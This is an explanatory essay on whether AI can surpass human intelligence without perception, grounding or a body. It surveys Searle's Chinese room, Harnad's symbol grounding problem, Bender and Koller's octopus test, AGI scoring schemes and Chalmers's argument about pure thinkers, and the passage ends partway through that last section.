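# Can AI surpass human intelligence without human perception and grounding in reality?

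## What does the argument say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do things people do by thinking, such as answering questions, planning a trip or proving a theorem. Some philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists hold that these systems cannot match human intelligence, let alone surpass it, because they do not perceive the world, live in it or have bodies as people do. The dispute is partly about machines and partly about what intelligence requires, and people on both sides often mean different things by the same sentence.

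A short recent statement comes from a linguist and a biologist at the University of Western Australia. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, describe human intelligence as social, embodied and collective. Infants learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and on this view those early experiences support abstract reasoning later in life. AI, they write, "lacks this grounding": a chatbot picks up statistical patterns in text and has no lived experience to give the words meaning. Stripped down, the argument runs:

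1. AI lacks human perception and the grounding in reality that comes with it.
2. Intelligence at the human level requires that perception and grounding.
3. Therefore AI cannot reach the human level, let alone exceed it.

The conclusion follows only if each term keeps the same meaning throughout the argument, and often the meanings change. For example, "AI" may refer to the chatbots of 2026 in the first line and to every machine anyone will ever build in the last.

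Rodriguez Louro and Rodger are more careful than the bare version of the argument. They say that talk of AI surpassing people is more hype than insight until machines can take part in the embodied, collective side of thinking, and they see no evidence that machines can. So they doubt that AI will surpass people but don't rule it out. They also call the comparison a category error, which fits awkwardly with their other claim, because if nobody can sensibly rank the two kinds of intelligence, then people do not come out ahead either. Two of their objections would apply even to a machine with perfect eyesight. They point out that science and language are the work of many people over generations, while AI companies measure their systems against individuals, and that about 80% of online content is in just ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

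### How the systems work

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. Given the words "she burned her tongue on the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

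In the second stage of training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of output that earn a reward. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, come from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers also train many models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Browning and LeCun's 2022 essay, *AI and the limits of language*, describes a language model as a system for predicting likely next words. That description fits the first stage, but a model rewarded for correct proofs is trained toward a different goal from one trained only to resemble its source texts.

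A multimodal model, unlike a text-only model, has received images, sound or other sensor data. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models are usually built. An encoder turns a picture or a sound into lists of numbers, and an interface converts those numbers into a form that the language model can process alongside text. Some systems add a generator that produces images or speech. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, accepts text, images and audio, so a premise about systems that learn "from text" does not describe it.

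An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a computer's controls, with software that lets it plan, act, read the result and try again. Developers also combine several agents into one system, so Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's claim that AI processes information in isolation is hard to apply to AI in general. Most agents act only on digital things, but in robotics, related models turn camera images and a spoken instruction into motor commands. The *International AI Safety Report*, using evidence up to December 2025, says the best of these models can carry out the instruction "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled room, but still cope badly with odd-shaped objects and unexpected events.

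### Perception, grounding and embodiment

Perception is the process by which a creature takes in information about its surroundings through the senses and interprets it. A lecture at Gresham College (2026) sets out the view, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to encounter and corrects its predictions using signals from the senses. A language model in training also makes predictions and has them corrected, but if it is trained only on text, the corrections come from what people wrote rather than from light, sound and pressure.

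Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or internal state to the thing in the world it is about, such as the word "kettle" to kettles. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them and not only to the people who read them.

Embodiment here means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. A running program is physical, since it occupies chips and draws current, but that is not enough to make it embodied. The University of Minnesota's *Can minds be disembodied?*, the notice for a lecture by the philosopher Hong Yu Wong, raises the question of whether the physical realisation that materialists typically require of a mind amounts to having a body. Kadambi and colleagues divide embodiment into an external kind, which covers dealings with the surroundings, and an internal kind,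 which covers hunger, temperature and the other states that an organism has to keep within narrow limits to stay alive. They observe that AI research has concentrated on the external kind, although some work in soft robotics, which tries to make machines more like living bodies, has begun to model the internal kind.

### Where the versions part ways

People who say that AI lacks grounding disagree, often without noticing, about which systems they mean. Browning and LeCun criticize models that learn from language alone. They argue that most human and animal knowledge never takes the form of words or symbols, so a system trained on words will fall short of human intelligence "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe" (quoted in The Decoder). Because they attribute the limit to language, their argument doesn't apply to a machine that learns from video. Kadambi and colleagues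 extend the criticism to multimodal models. Peter Denning, a computer scientist whose 2026 analysis is the subject of SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence*, goes further still. He argues that even a robot that watched and imitated skilled people would lack something because it has no biological body.

The broadest version of the argument applies to every computer. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs it from the work of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. They argue that some systems are so complex and so sensitive to small differences that no computer can model them reliably. Yet people cope in a world full of such systems. If human brains were computers, they could cope only by modelling some of these systems adequately, which the first premise rules out. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that brains are not computers, and that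 people cope through direct physical interaction with their surroundings that no program could reproduce. Simon rejects the argument and defends the view that human intelligence is computational. This version has little in common with Browning and LeCun's. Giving a computer cameras and limbs would answer theirs but not Landgrebe and Smith's, because a computer would still be controlling the limbs.

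The versions of the argument also differ over what AI lacks. It may be information that never gets into text or, as Rodriguez Louro and Rodger suggest, meaning. For Denning, a large part of it is skill. A virtuoso violinist cannot tell a pupil in words how to play beautifully, because some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that a person has it but cannot fully put it into words. Denning also includes felt experience, since a robot cannot grasp how the music feels to the player or the audience. Kadambi and colleagues similarly note that models interpret "heat" without ever feeling warmth, but they put more weight on a stake in survival. An organism that misjudges its situation may die, whereas an AI system faces no built-in consequences of that sort, as Kadambi tells McNulty (2026) in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*.

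A critic may mean that AI lacks input, skill, internal states that it must regulate, or felt experience, and each calls for a different remedy and a different test. Sensors can supply at least some of the missing input. Missing skill shows up as bad performance, so an observer can check whether it persists. Kadambi and colleagues want engineers to build internal states that a system must regulate, but do not think that this means copying human biology. A machine might lack felt experience entirely and still play the violin to a standard that no listener could fault, in which case the lack would not limit what the machine can do.

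The conclusion also varies in strength. The mildest version is only that AI is different from human intelligence. A stronger one is that present systems are worse. Kadambi and colleagues support the stronger version with a test in which a person sees a few moving dots and at once recognises someone walking. A multimodal model described a slightly rotated still image of this kind as looking like a constellation. They also report that Google's Gemini 2.0 failed on such figures, while its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did markedly better, though small rotations could still cause errors. The gap was therefore already narrowing when they wrote, and they expect more training and better designs to narrow it further.

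The strongest conclusion is that machines will never match people. This means that a class of systems cannot pass some level of ability, at or below the human level, whatever their data, computing power or training. If the class includes every possible machine of some kind, the claim is one of principle, and failures by existing systems cannot establish it. It needs a reason why nothing engineers might add would help. Browning and LeCun offer such a reason for text-only models, and Landgrebe and Smith offer one for computers in general. Denning's reason is that computers can work only on what people can encode in physical form, and tacit knowledge is hard to encode. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger do not really offer a reason, beyond the absence of evidence so far.

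### What it would mean to surpass people

Like "AI", "surpass" can mean several things. It can mean being better than people at one task, which machines achieved long ago. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat a human champion at the board game Go in 2016. It can mean being better at most tasks, but then the answer depends on how we count tasks and whether proving a theorem counts as much as folding a shirt. It can also mean being better at every task a person can do, including housework, or having superior understanding. Task performance can settle the question of understanding only if we already accept that understanding shows itself in performance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a framework called "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a rough name for AI with the range of a human mind). The framework separates depth, how well a system does a given task,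 from breadth, how many kinds of task it can do. AlphaGo, for example, had great depth but almost no breadth.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to make the idea measurable. For them, an AI counts as AGI once it equals or outdoes a well-educated adult both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. To test for it they borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have drawn from over a century of test results. They take ten broad abilities, give each a tenth of the marks, and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. Their scores for two OpenAI models were:

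| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

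Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so the totals are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The design of the scale is more useful for this question than the scores. Seeing and hearing carry 20 of the 100 points, so a text-only model could not score above 80 however well it reasoned. On this scale, part of the premise that human-level intelligence requires perception is true by definition. But a blind adult would also lose points, and few people would conclude that blindness lowers intelligence.

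Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out touch and movement, because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". But the human theory includes both. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of the theory's sixteen broad abilities, which include smell, touch, the sense of one's own bodily movement and motor skill. A believer in embodiment would say that Hendrycks and colleagues have assumed the point in dispute, that a mind can be tested separately from its body.

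A full score would show that a system equals one highly proficient adult across a broad range of mental tasks, but not that it exceeds people. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for an AI that greatly outdoes humans in virtually all domains, and "Replacement AI" for one that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply, including physical work. They also do not compare AI with humanity as a whole, as Rodriguez Louro and Rodger want. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition omits autonomous action and does not specify whether good performance in response to a prompt is enough.

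The total can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90 points overall but zero for storing memories would be like a person with amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and treats general intelligence as adequate ability in every domain, so one severe weakness counts heavily against the whole. An average is a reasonable guide to whether AI beats people at most things, but the lowest score is a better guide to whether it can do "everything a person can do".

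### Different does not mean worse

People who doubt the argument from perception often compare AI to an aeroplane, which has no feathers and does not flap its wings, yet flies faster and carries more than any bird. The comparison shows that a critic who moves from "AI works differently" to "AI is inferior" needs the further premise that the missing feature does a job nothing else can do. Flight requires lift, but feathers are only one way of getting it. So the critic has to show that human perception is indispensable to intelligence, as lift is to flight.

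However, the comparison with flight helps the doubters less than they tend to suppose. Engineers can measure speed, height and load, and nobody disputes what the figures mean, but people do dispute what counts as intelligence. Birds, bats and insects all fly, and only birds have feathers, so anyone could see that feathers were optional. Humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, so it is hard to tell which of our features are essential to it and which are accidents of how it came about. An airliner also surpasses birds only in the weaker sense of the word, at the tasks its builders cared about. It cannot perch on a branch or feed itself. The aeroplane shows that a machine can outdo nature by other means, but leaves open whether this is possible for thinking. Anyone who thinks it can't be done has to identify something that only grounding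 can do, and one candidate is giving words their meaning.

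## Do words need a link to the senses to mean anything?

The shape of the word "kettle" has no connection to kettles. People supply the connection because they have seen and used kettles, and a program that only sorts and rearranges the word seems to add no such connection. People often cite three classic statements of this argument together, from 1980, 1990 and 2020, but the three differ on what a machine would need for its words to mean anything, and on whether a lack of meaning would ever show in its behavior.

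### A man who follows rules

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the philosopher John Searle, responds to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people infer that he did not. Schank's program could answer such questions because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts claimed that such a program literally understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle called this position "strong AI" and argued against it. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

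In his thought experiment, Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing which, unknown to him, they call a script, a story and questions. With the second and third batches come rules in English, which they call "the program". The rules tell him how to match the symbols by shape alone and which Chinese symbols to hand back. The people outside call the symbols he returns "answers". Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he still understands no Chinese. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but in that case he knows what the words mean.

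Searle in the room has everything that Schank's computer has, so if he doesn't understand the Chinese stories, the computer doesn't either. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. A program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape), but syntax does not supply semantics (what the symbols mean).

Many of Searle's critics replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Searle added that if the right inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, we might have to say that the stomach understands, since at some level of description it processes information too.

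The weak point in this answer is the step from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands". People are unaware of most of what their brains do, so the man's report that he sees only squiggles may not show that nothing in him understands. The story also leaves out the scale of the work. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has more than 100 billion weights and uses roughly all of them to produce each piece of a word. A man doing one multiplication a second would need over 3,000 years to produce a single piece. Our intuitions about a man shuffling papers may be unreliable for a process that large, although size alone doesn't show that any understanding is present.

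Another group of critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to see and limbs to act. Searle replied by imagining his room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. His argument therefore doesn't support the view that AI needs senses, since it implies that a robot that sees and walks by running a program understands no more than Schank's computer did.

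He says much the same about a program that simulates every firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a vast set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and concludes that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation leaves out the brain's causal powers, the physical and chemical properties that produce understanding. He says that whether other materials could also have these powers is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll.

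According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle meant to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think, now or in the future. His argument puts no limit on how well they can perform, because he assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. The reasoning would be the same if he had assumed they were better.

### A dictionary with no way out

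In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad treated Searle's example as a case of a wider problem, which he believed engineers could solve. He also defined his target, the symbol system, more exactly than Searle had. In his definition, a symbol system consists of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes. Explicit rules combine and recombine the tokens by shape alone, and someone can systematically interpret them as standing for things. Harnad wrote that this interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", just as the meaning of a printed book depends on its readers.

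Harnad illustrates the problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone. Each definition would lead you only to more unfamiliar symbols, so looking words up would never be enough to tell you what any of them means. Harnad calls this difficult but not hopeless. People have deciphered ancient scripts and secret codes in a similar way, because they already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world. He thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese as your *first* language from the same dictionary, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in this position.

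The usual answer in 1990 was that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world in the right way, perhaps by attaching a camera to a program that already thinks. Harnad objects that finding the right connection is very nearly the whole problem of explaining how the mind works. His own proposal builds meaning up from the senses. A person looking at horses can tell one from another, and can also recognise each as a horse and not a donkey. Harnad suggests that we tell two horses apart by comparing internal copies of the shapes they cast on the retina. These copies are no use for recognition, because there are far too many of them and they shade into one another. Instead we need a filter, mostly learned, that keeps only the features that separate horses from whatever we might confuse with them. We then apply the name "horse" to whatever passes the filter.

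Once a learner has some names of this kind, it can learn other words through definitions. If "horse" and "stripes" are both tied to sensory categories, then "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes, and a person who had never seen a zebra could use the definition to recognise one. The new word is grounded through the old ones. Harnad's account therefore requires only a base of words with their own links to the senses, which language can extend indefinitely.

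Harnad also proposes a behavioural test of whether a system's symbols are grounded. Besides being a proper symbol system, it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A robot could pass this test. Harnad admits that passing would not guarantee "subjective meaning", but he doubts we could ever get closer. Searle would not have accepted a robot's performance as evidence at all once he knew it was running a program.

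Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he suggested using them as the filters that connect names to things. A text-only language model is neither a symbol system in his sense nor a filter of this kind, because it is a neural network that takes in only words.

### Learning from messages alone

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, put the question to language models directly. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, even in principle, and they begin with definitions. Form is whatever is observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as

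M ⊆ E × I

where M is a set of pairs (e, i), e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the purpose for which a speaker uses the expression. To understand someone is to work out i from e. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. The training data of a language model contain only the e's, so on this view the model has too little to learn from if it is to discover which i's go with them.

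In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

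While A makes small talk, the octopus may pass for B. Then she invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks B for suggestions. The octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but it has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!" Bender and Koller accept that this reply might satisfy her. The deception fails when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. A useful reply would have to connect words to real objects, which the octopus has never been able to do.

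Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it lacks meaning. When they tried the bear question on GPT-2, an early model, it gave useless answers. Three years later, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière observed in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models by then often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They therefore retold the story with an octopus whose deception the castaways might never detect.

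One reason for the difference is that the octopus only overhears two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes engineering manuals, physics textbooks and people's accounts of meeting bears. People have written down that rope bends, that sticks can be sharpened and that coconuts are heavy. Bender and Koller could answer that all this is still form. Their example is a model trained on every well-formed Java program on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never shown what any program does when it runs. Real collections of code, however, usually include tests that state what a program should return for a given input. Ordinary prose likewise reports what happened when somebody did something. Testing models on new questions can show whether such reports carry enough information to answer them, which a definition of meaning can't settle in advance.

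Bender and Koller argue that people find a machine's replies meaningful because listeners supply much of the meaning in a conversation themselves. A reads a purpose into messages that seem to come from B because English sentences usually have one. This explains why small talk is a poor test of understanding. It explains much less about instructions that a person can carry out, because a catapult built from bad instructions will not throw a coconut, however charitably its builder read them.

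### Which link matters?

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models face a version of Harnad's problem, which they call the vector grounding problem. A model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends only on other text. Moving from one list of numbers to another seems no better than moving from one dictionary entry to another. The question is whether anything inside the model is about the world without a person to interpret it, not whether the model understands language or has a mind.

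They argue that the trouble comes partly from researchers using "grounding" to mean five different things. In each of them, a word or a representation (a pattern inside a system that carries information about something) is linked to something else.

| Kind of grounding | What a representation is linked to | Example for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing in the world that it stands for | Actual dogs |
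| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations in the same system | A mental image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words | "Pet", "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of the word | Two people making sure they mean the same animal |
| Epistemic | A store of knowledge | A database of facts about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds link representations to more representations. A mental image of a dog, for example, is another pattern inside the system, and we still need to know what makes it an image of a dog. Links among words aren't enough either, because many different networks of words could be coherent, and something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the right kind to ask about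 but says the problem remains unsolved.

The criticism is somewhat unfair to Harnad. He says that a causal chain connects objects to sensory categories. It runs from the object to the sense organ and leaves changes in a learner who has dealt with such objects before. His account therefore already connects representations to something other than more representations. The real disagreement is about whether the chain has to run through the system's own senses.

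Coelho Mollo and Millière think words can have meaning without a link to the senses. Drawing on mainstream philosophical theories of representation, they set two conditions for an internal state to represent something. First, the state must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. But smoke doesn't represent fire, partly because smoke can't be mistaken. So the state must also have been selected, through evolution, learning or training, because it carries that information. For example, certain cells in the brain's visual area respond to edges, and evolution favoured them for doing so. Their function is therefore to detect edges, and responding when no edge is in view is an error.

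In a more recent post on the Brains Blog, a philosophy site, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a language model could meet both conditions. The training text carries information about the world because what people wrote depended on what they saw and did. The link is indirect, but we also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly. They argue that selection could come mainly from the further training that developers give a chatbot to make it helpful and accurate. Suppose an internal pattern helps the model correctly identify which of two metals melts first. If training strengthens the pattern because the answers are true, the pattern has been selected for carrying information about metals. They also suggest, more cautiously, that predicting text may sometimes be enough on its own, as when a model trained on the moves of a board game develops internal states that track the position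 on the board.

How well this works depends on what the training rewards. Human raters reward answers that look right to them, so where they are mistaken, training may favor wrong answers that they find convincing. An automatic check on a program or a proof supports the argument better, because the result doesn't depend on what anyone finds convincing.

If referential grounding requires only these two conditions, it doesn't require a body or several kinds of input. To show that these aren't sufficient either, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything a person perceives and every movement the person makes. Millions of people have one from birth, and engineers train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds of experience from what came before. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel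 of a kick, so the word would have full sensorimotor grounding. But the network has learned only to continue recordings of other people's lives, much as a language model continues other people's sentences. Likewise, connecting a language model to a robot doesn't give the model new powers of reference if another program controls the robot's movements. They take a different view of newer robot models whose training ties perception and action to success at a task, because that training can select internal states because they help bring about particular outcomes in the world.

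They accept that the recordings would be richer than text and would give the imaginary network far more information about how the world is built and how people affect it. They expect that this network would speak more convincingly than a language model, but they treat the difference between the two as one of degree.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the Brains Blog post, objects that the account attributes meaning to too many systems. Engineers also choose the internal states of a simple automatic controller, the kind that keeps a machine at a set speed or temperature, because those states guide successful behaviour. The controller's states would then seem to have meaning too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they don't claim that meeting their conditions gives a system understanding or a mind. But if a system this simple can have meaning of this sort, having it is little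 evidence of how capable a system is.

### Words with a history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen, uses externalism to defend the idea that language models' words can refer to things. Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam, who helped develop it, admitted he could not tell an elm from a beech. When he said "elm" he still meant elms, because other people in his community could tell the trees apart. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. A name passes from one speaker to the next in a chain that leads back to its bearer, so somebody far along the chain can use it to refer to a person they know almost nothing about.

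Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to text. The strings of letters in a model's training data are more than shapes because they come from people who were using them to talk about things such as elms or Paris. They conclude that this history may be enough for the model's own words to refer to those things. If they are right, the octopus's messages may be about coconuts even though it could not recognise one, because it picked up the word from two people who know what coconuts are.

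*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects this conclusion. It argues that because people use the same expression for different things on different occasions, we need the speaker's intentions to decide which meaning is right. Large language models (LLMs), it claims, lack the necessary intentions, so their outputs have no meaning. The objection bears on Kripke's account too, since he requires anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. A word's history may therefore not give it meaning when a model uses it.

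It is disputed whether anything in a language model functions as an intention. But when a model writes a page about flooding and uses "bank" throughout to mean the side of a river, some process in the model selects that meaning and keeps it consistent. The page is just as useful to someone who lives by the river whether or not that process counts as an intention.

### Borrowed grounding

In his dialogue with GPT-4 in *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) still says that the chatbot doesn't understand, but he admits to being surprised and says that nobody knows how it does what it does. He distinguishes two versions of the test that Alan Turing proposed for machine thinking. To pass T2, a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in everything it can do with words. To pass T3, it must also be indistinguishable in everything it can do with things, so it must be a robot. Harnad thinks that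 Searle's room argument works against a T2 machine, because Searle could run the program himself, but not against a T3 robot, because no one becomes a robot by following its program. Searle disagreed, believing that the argument would still work if the room were moved into the robot.

To explain the success of ungrounded models, Harnad offers some "hunches" about constraints that appear only in very large amounts of language. One is that verbal definitions draw on direct sensory grounding. The people who wrote the text had already learned to tell horses from donkeys by sight, and their sentences reflect that distinction. Another is that the structure of a large enough body of propositions may partly resemble the structure of what they describe. He also suggests that neural networks may come to separate categories sharply, as human perception does. If true, these conjectures help explain why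 a machine can get so far without grounding of its own, but they don't establish a limit on how far it can get.

Harnad treats GPT-4 as a purely verbal machine, but Coelho Mollo and Millière list it among the models trained on images as well as text. A neural network that learns to name things from pictures is close to the mechanism Harnad proposed in 1990, although it would still be far from passing T3.

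In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems as objects joined by arrows, to compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. In one, a person consults written material and interprets it. In the other, a person prompts a language model trained on the same sort of material and interprets its output. An arrow leading straight from people to the world represents experience, and the model's route has no such arrow. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models get around the symbol grounding problem, rather than solving it, by borrowing content that people have already grounded.

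They also define success exactly. Let h be a person's situation, including what the person knows and wants to find out. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an idealised person could draw from reliable material in that situation, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader takes from the model's output. The model succeeds when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that it makes no claim the idealised person could not also have reached. A hallucination is any claim that breaks this rule, so a lucky guess can be a hallucination and still be true. A falsehood that the idealised person would also have drawn from the material doesn't count as one. Ambiguous prompts make success harder. If someone asks about the weather in Cambridge, and the prompt could refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts, the only safe claims are those that hold on both readings.

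This is a demanding standard. A model can never surpass the idealised person, because any claim beyond that person's reach counts as a failure by definition. But the idealised person is much better informed than any real one, so a model that always matched this benchmark, on every subject, would know more than anyone who has ever lived, even though all its grounding would come from people.

Floridi and colleagues believe that hallucinations are intrinsic to how these models work, although they recommend better data, tools and checking to make them rarer. They describe training as turning human text into a dataset and the dataset into a model, which leaves out reinforcement learning with automatic checks. People still contribute by writing a proof checker's rules, but when the checker rejects a step, the model receives a correction that was not in the human text.

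### What does borrowing limit?

These thought experiments don't show that ability depends on meaning. Searle describes perfect answers without meaning, while Putnam describes a man whose word "elm" has its full meaning although he can't pick out an elm. If performance and meaning can each exist without the other, we can't infer how well a machine will perform from whether its words mean anything.

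Borrowed information can lead to knowledge that none of its sources had, but it has limits. Relying on it is like sailing by a sea chart. A navigator who has never visited a coast can use other people's surveys to sail along it safely, and by comparing two surveys she may find a passage that neither surveyor noticed. But the chart won't show a sandbank that has moved since the surveys, and if both surveyors made the same mistake, she can't detect it from the charts alone.

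A text-only model is in a similar position. It can't recognise an actual coconut, because it receives only text. It depends on what people thought worth writing down, and it will tend to repeat errors that its sources share unless something else in its training or its tools corrects them. These limits would matter a great deal to A on her island, but they come from missing information, and more information can reduce them. The navigator can take soundings, and engineers can give a model a camera or let it run a program and read the result.

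A critic could still argue that some kinds of thinking need first-hand grounding that no amount of second-hand information can replace. That would be a claim about thought rather than about what words refer to, and the philosopher David Chalmers has argued that thinking without any senses is possible in principle.

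## Can a system think without senses or a body?

The idea that thought depends on the senses is much older than computers. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, and David Hume wrote that our simple ideas derive from impressions. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that a precise version of this idea, the "sense-thought thesis", is false. The thesis is that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense, either at the time of the thought or earlier. It therefore allows that someone who loses every sense could go on thinking with what they have already learned.

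Chalmers tests the thesis that thinking requires sensing as a claim about every possible thinker, since a claim about people alone would not apply to machines. He notes that Aristotle and Aquinas accepted the thesis for humans but thought that angels could think without sensing. He counts a system as sensing if it takes in input from outside, has sensory experience or uses picture-like representations, and he includes awareness of one's own body. This broad definition makes the thesis harder to refute, because more thinkers count as having senses.

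### The floating man and the pure thinker

In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so they cannot touch each other. Avicenna was sure that the man would affirm his own existence but nothing about his limbs or the outside world. The floating man thinks without using his senses, but he still has them, and he may feel his own body from within. Chalmers therefore describes a stricter case, a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery.

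No actual person is a pure thinker. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could touch, smell and taste, and Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never develop thought. He argues instead from what we can conceive. We seem able to conceive, without contradiction, of a computer that has no inputs, outputs or imagery and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless we find a "defeater", a reason to doubt either that it really is conceivable or that its being conceivable shows it is possible.

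The most important objection to the possibility of a pure thinker, one without senses, is that thinking may have a hidden essence. Before modern chemistry, people could easily conceive of water without hydrogen, but such water is impossible because water is H2O. Cognitive scientists might likewise discover that thinking always involves some process that needs senses. Chalmers considers five theories of what this process could be. Each has a weak version that applies to some thoughts and a strong version that applies to all of them, and only the strong version would rule out a pure thinker.

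| Theory | Strong version | Why Chalmers doubts the strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Every concept consists partly of sensory experience or representation | This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two" |
| Externalism | All thought depends partly on relations to the environment | Thinking about water may need a link to water, but thinking that two plus two is four does not seem to |
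| Extended mind | All thought consists partly of active use of outside tools | The usual argument compares tool use with thinking inside the head, so it assumes that some thinking needs no tools |
| Embodied mind | All thought consists partly of bodily processes | Recent reviews find the weak version much more plausible |
| Enactive mind | All thought consists partly of processes involving movement | Arithmetic may need mental action, but hardly bodily action |

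He admits that these quick arguments are far from conclusive, and that someone may still find a deep link between sensing and thought, at least in humans.

### What a pure thinker would lack

A pure thinker could have the concepts of number, self, object, cause and truth. It could wonder whether any other thinker exists, or suppose that three unknown quantities obey a certain law. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science of them. Chalmers expects it to think mainly about structure, meaning the relations between things, which a physicist's equations also describe.

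A system without senses could not fully possess concepts such as red, loud or painful, and it would not know how to ride a bicycle. It could grasp the mathematics of space, but perhaps not space as we experience it. It could not perceive an object in front of it and think "that one". Arguably, it could not think about Barack Obama or water specifically, because nothing would connect it to either.

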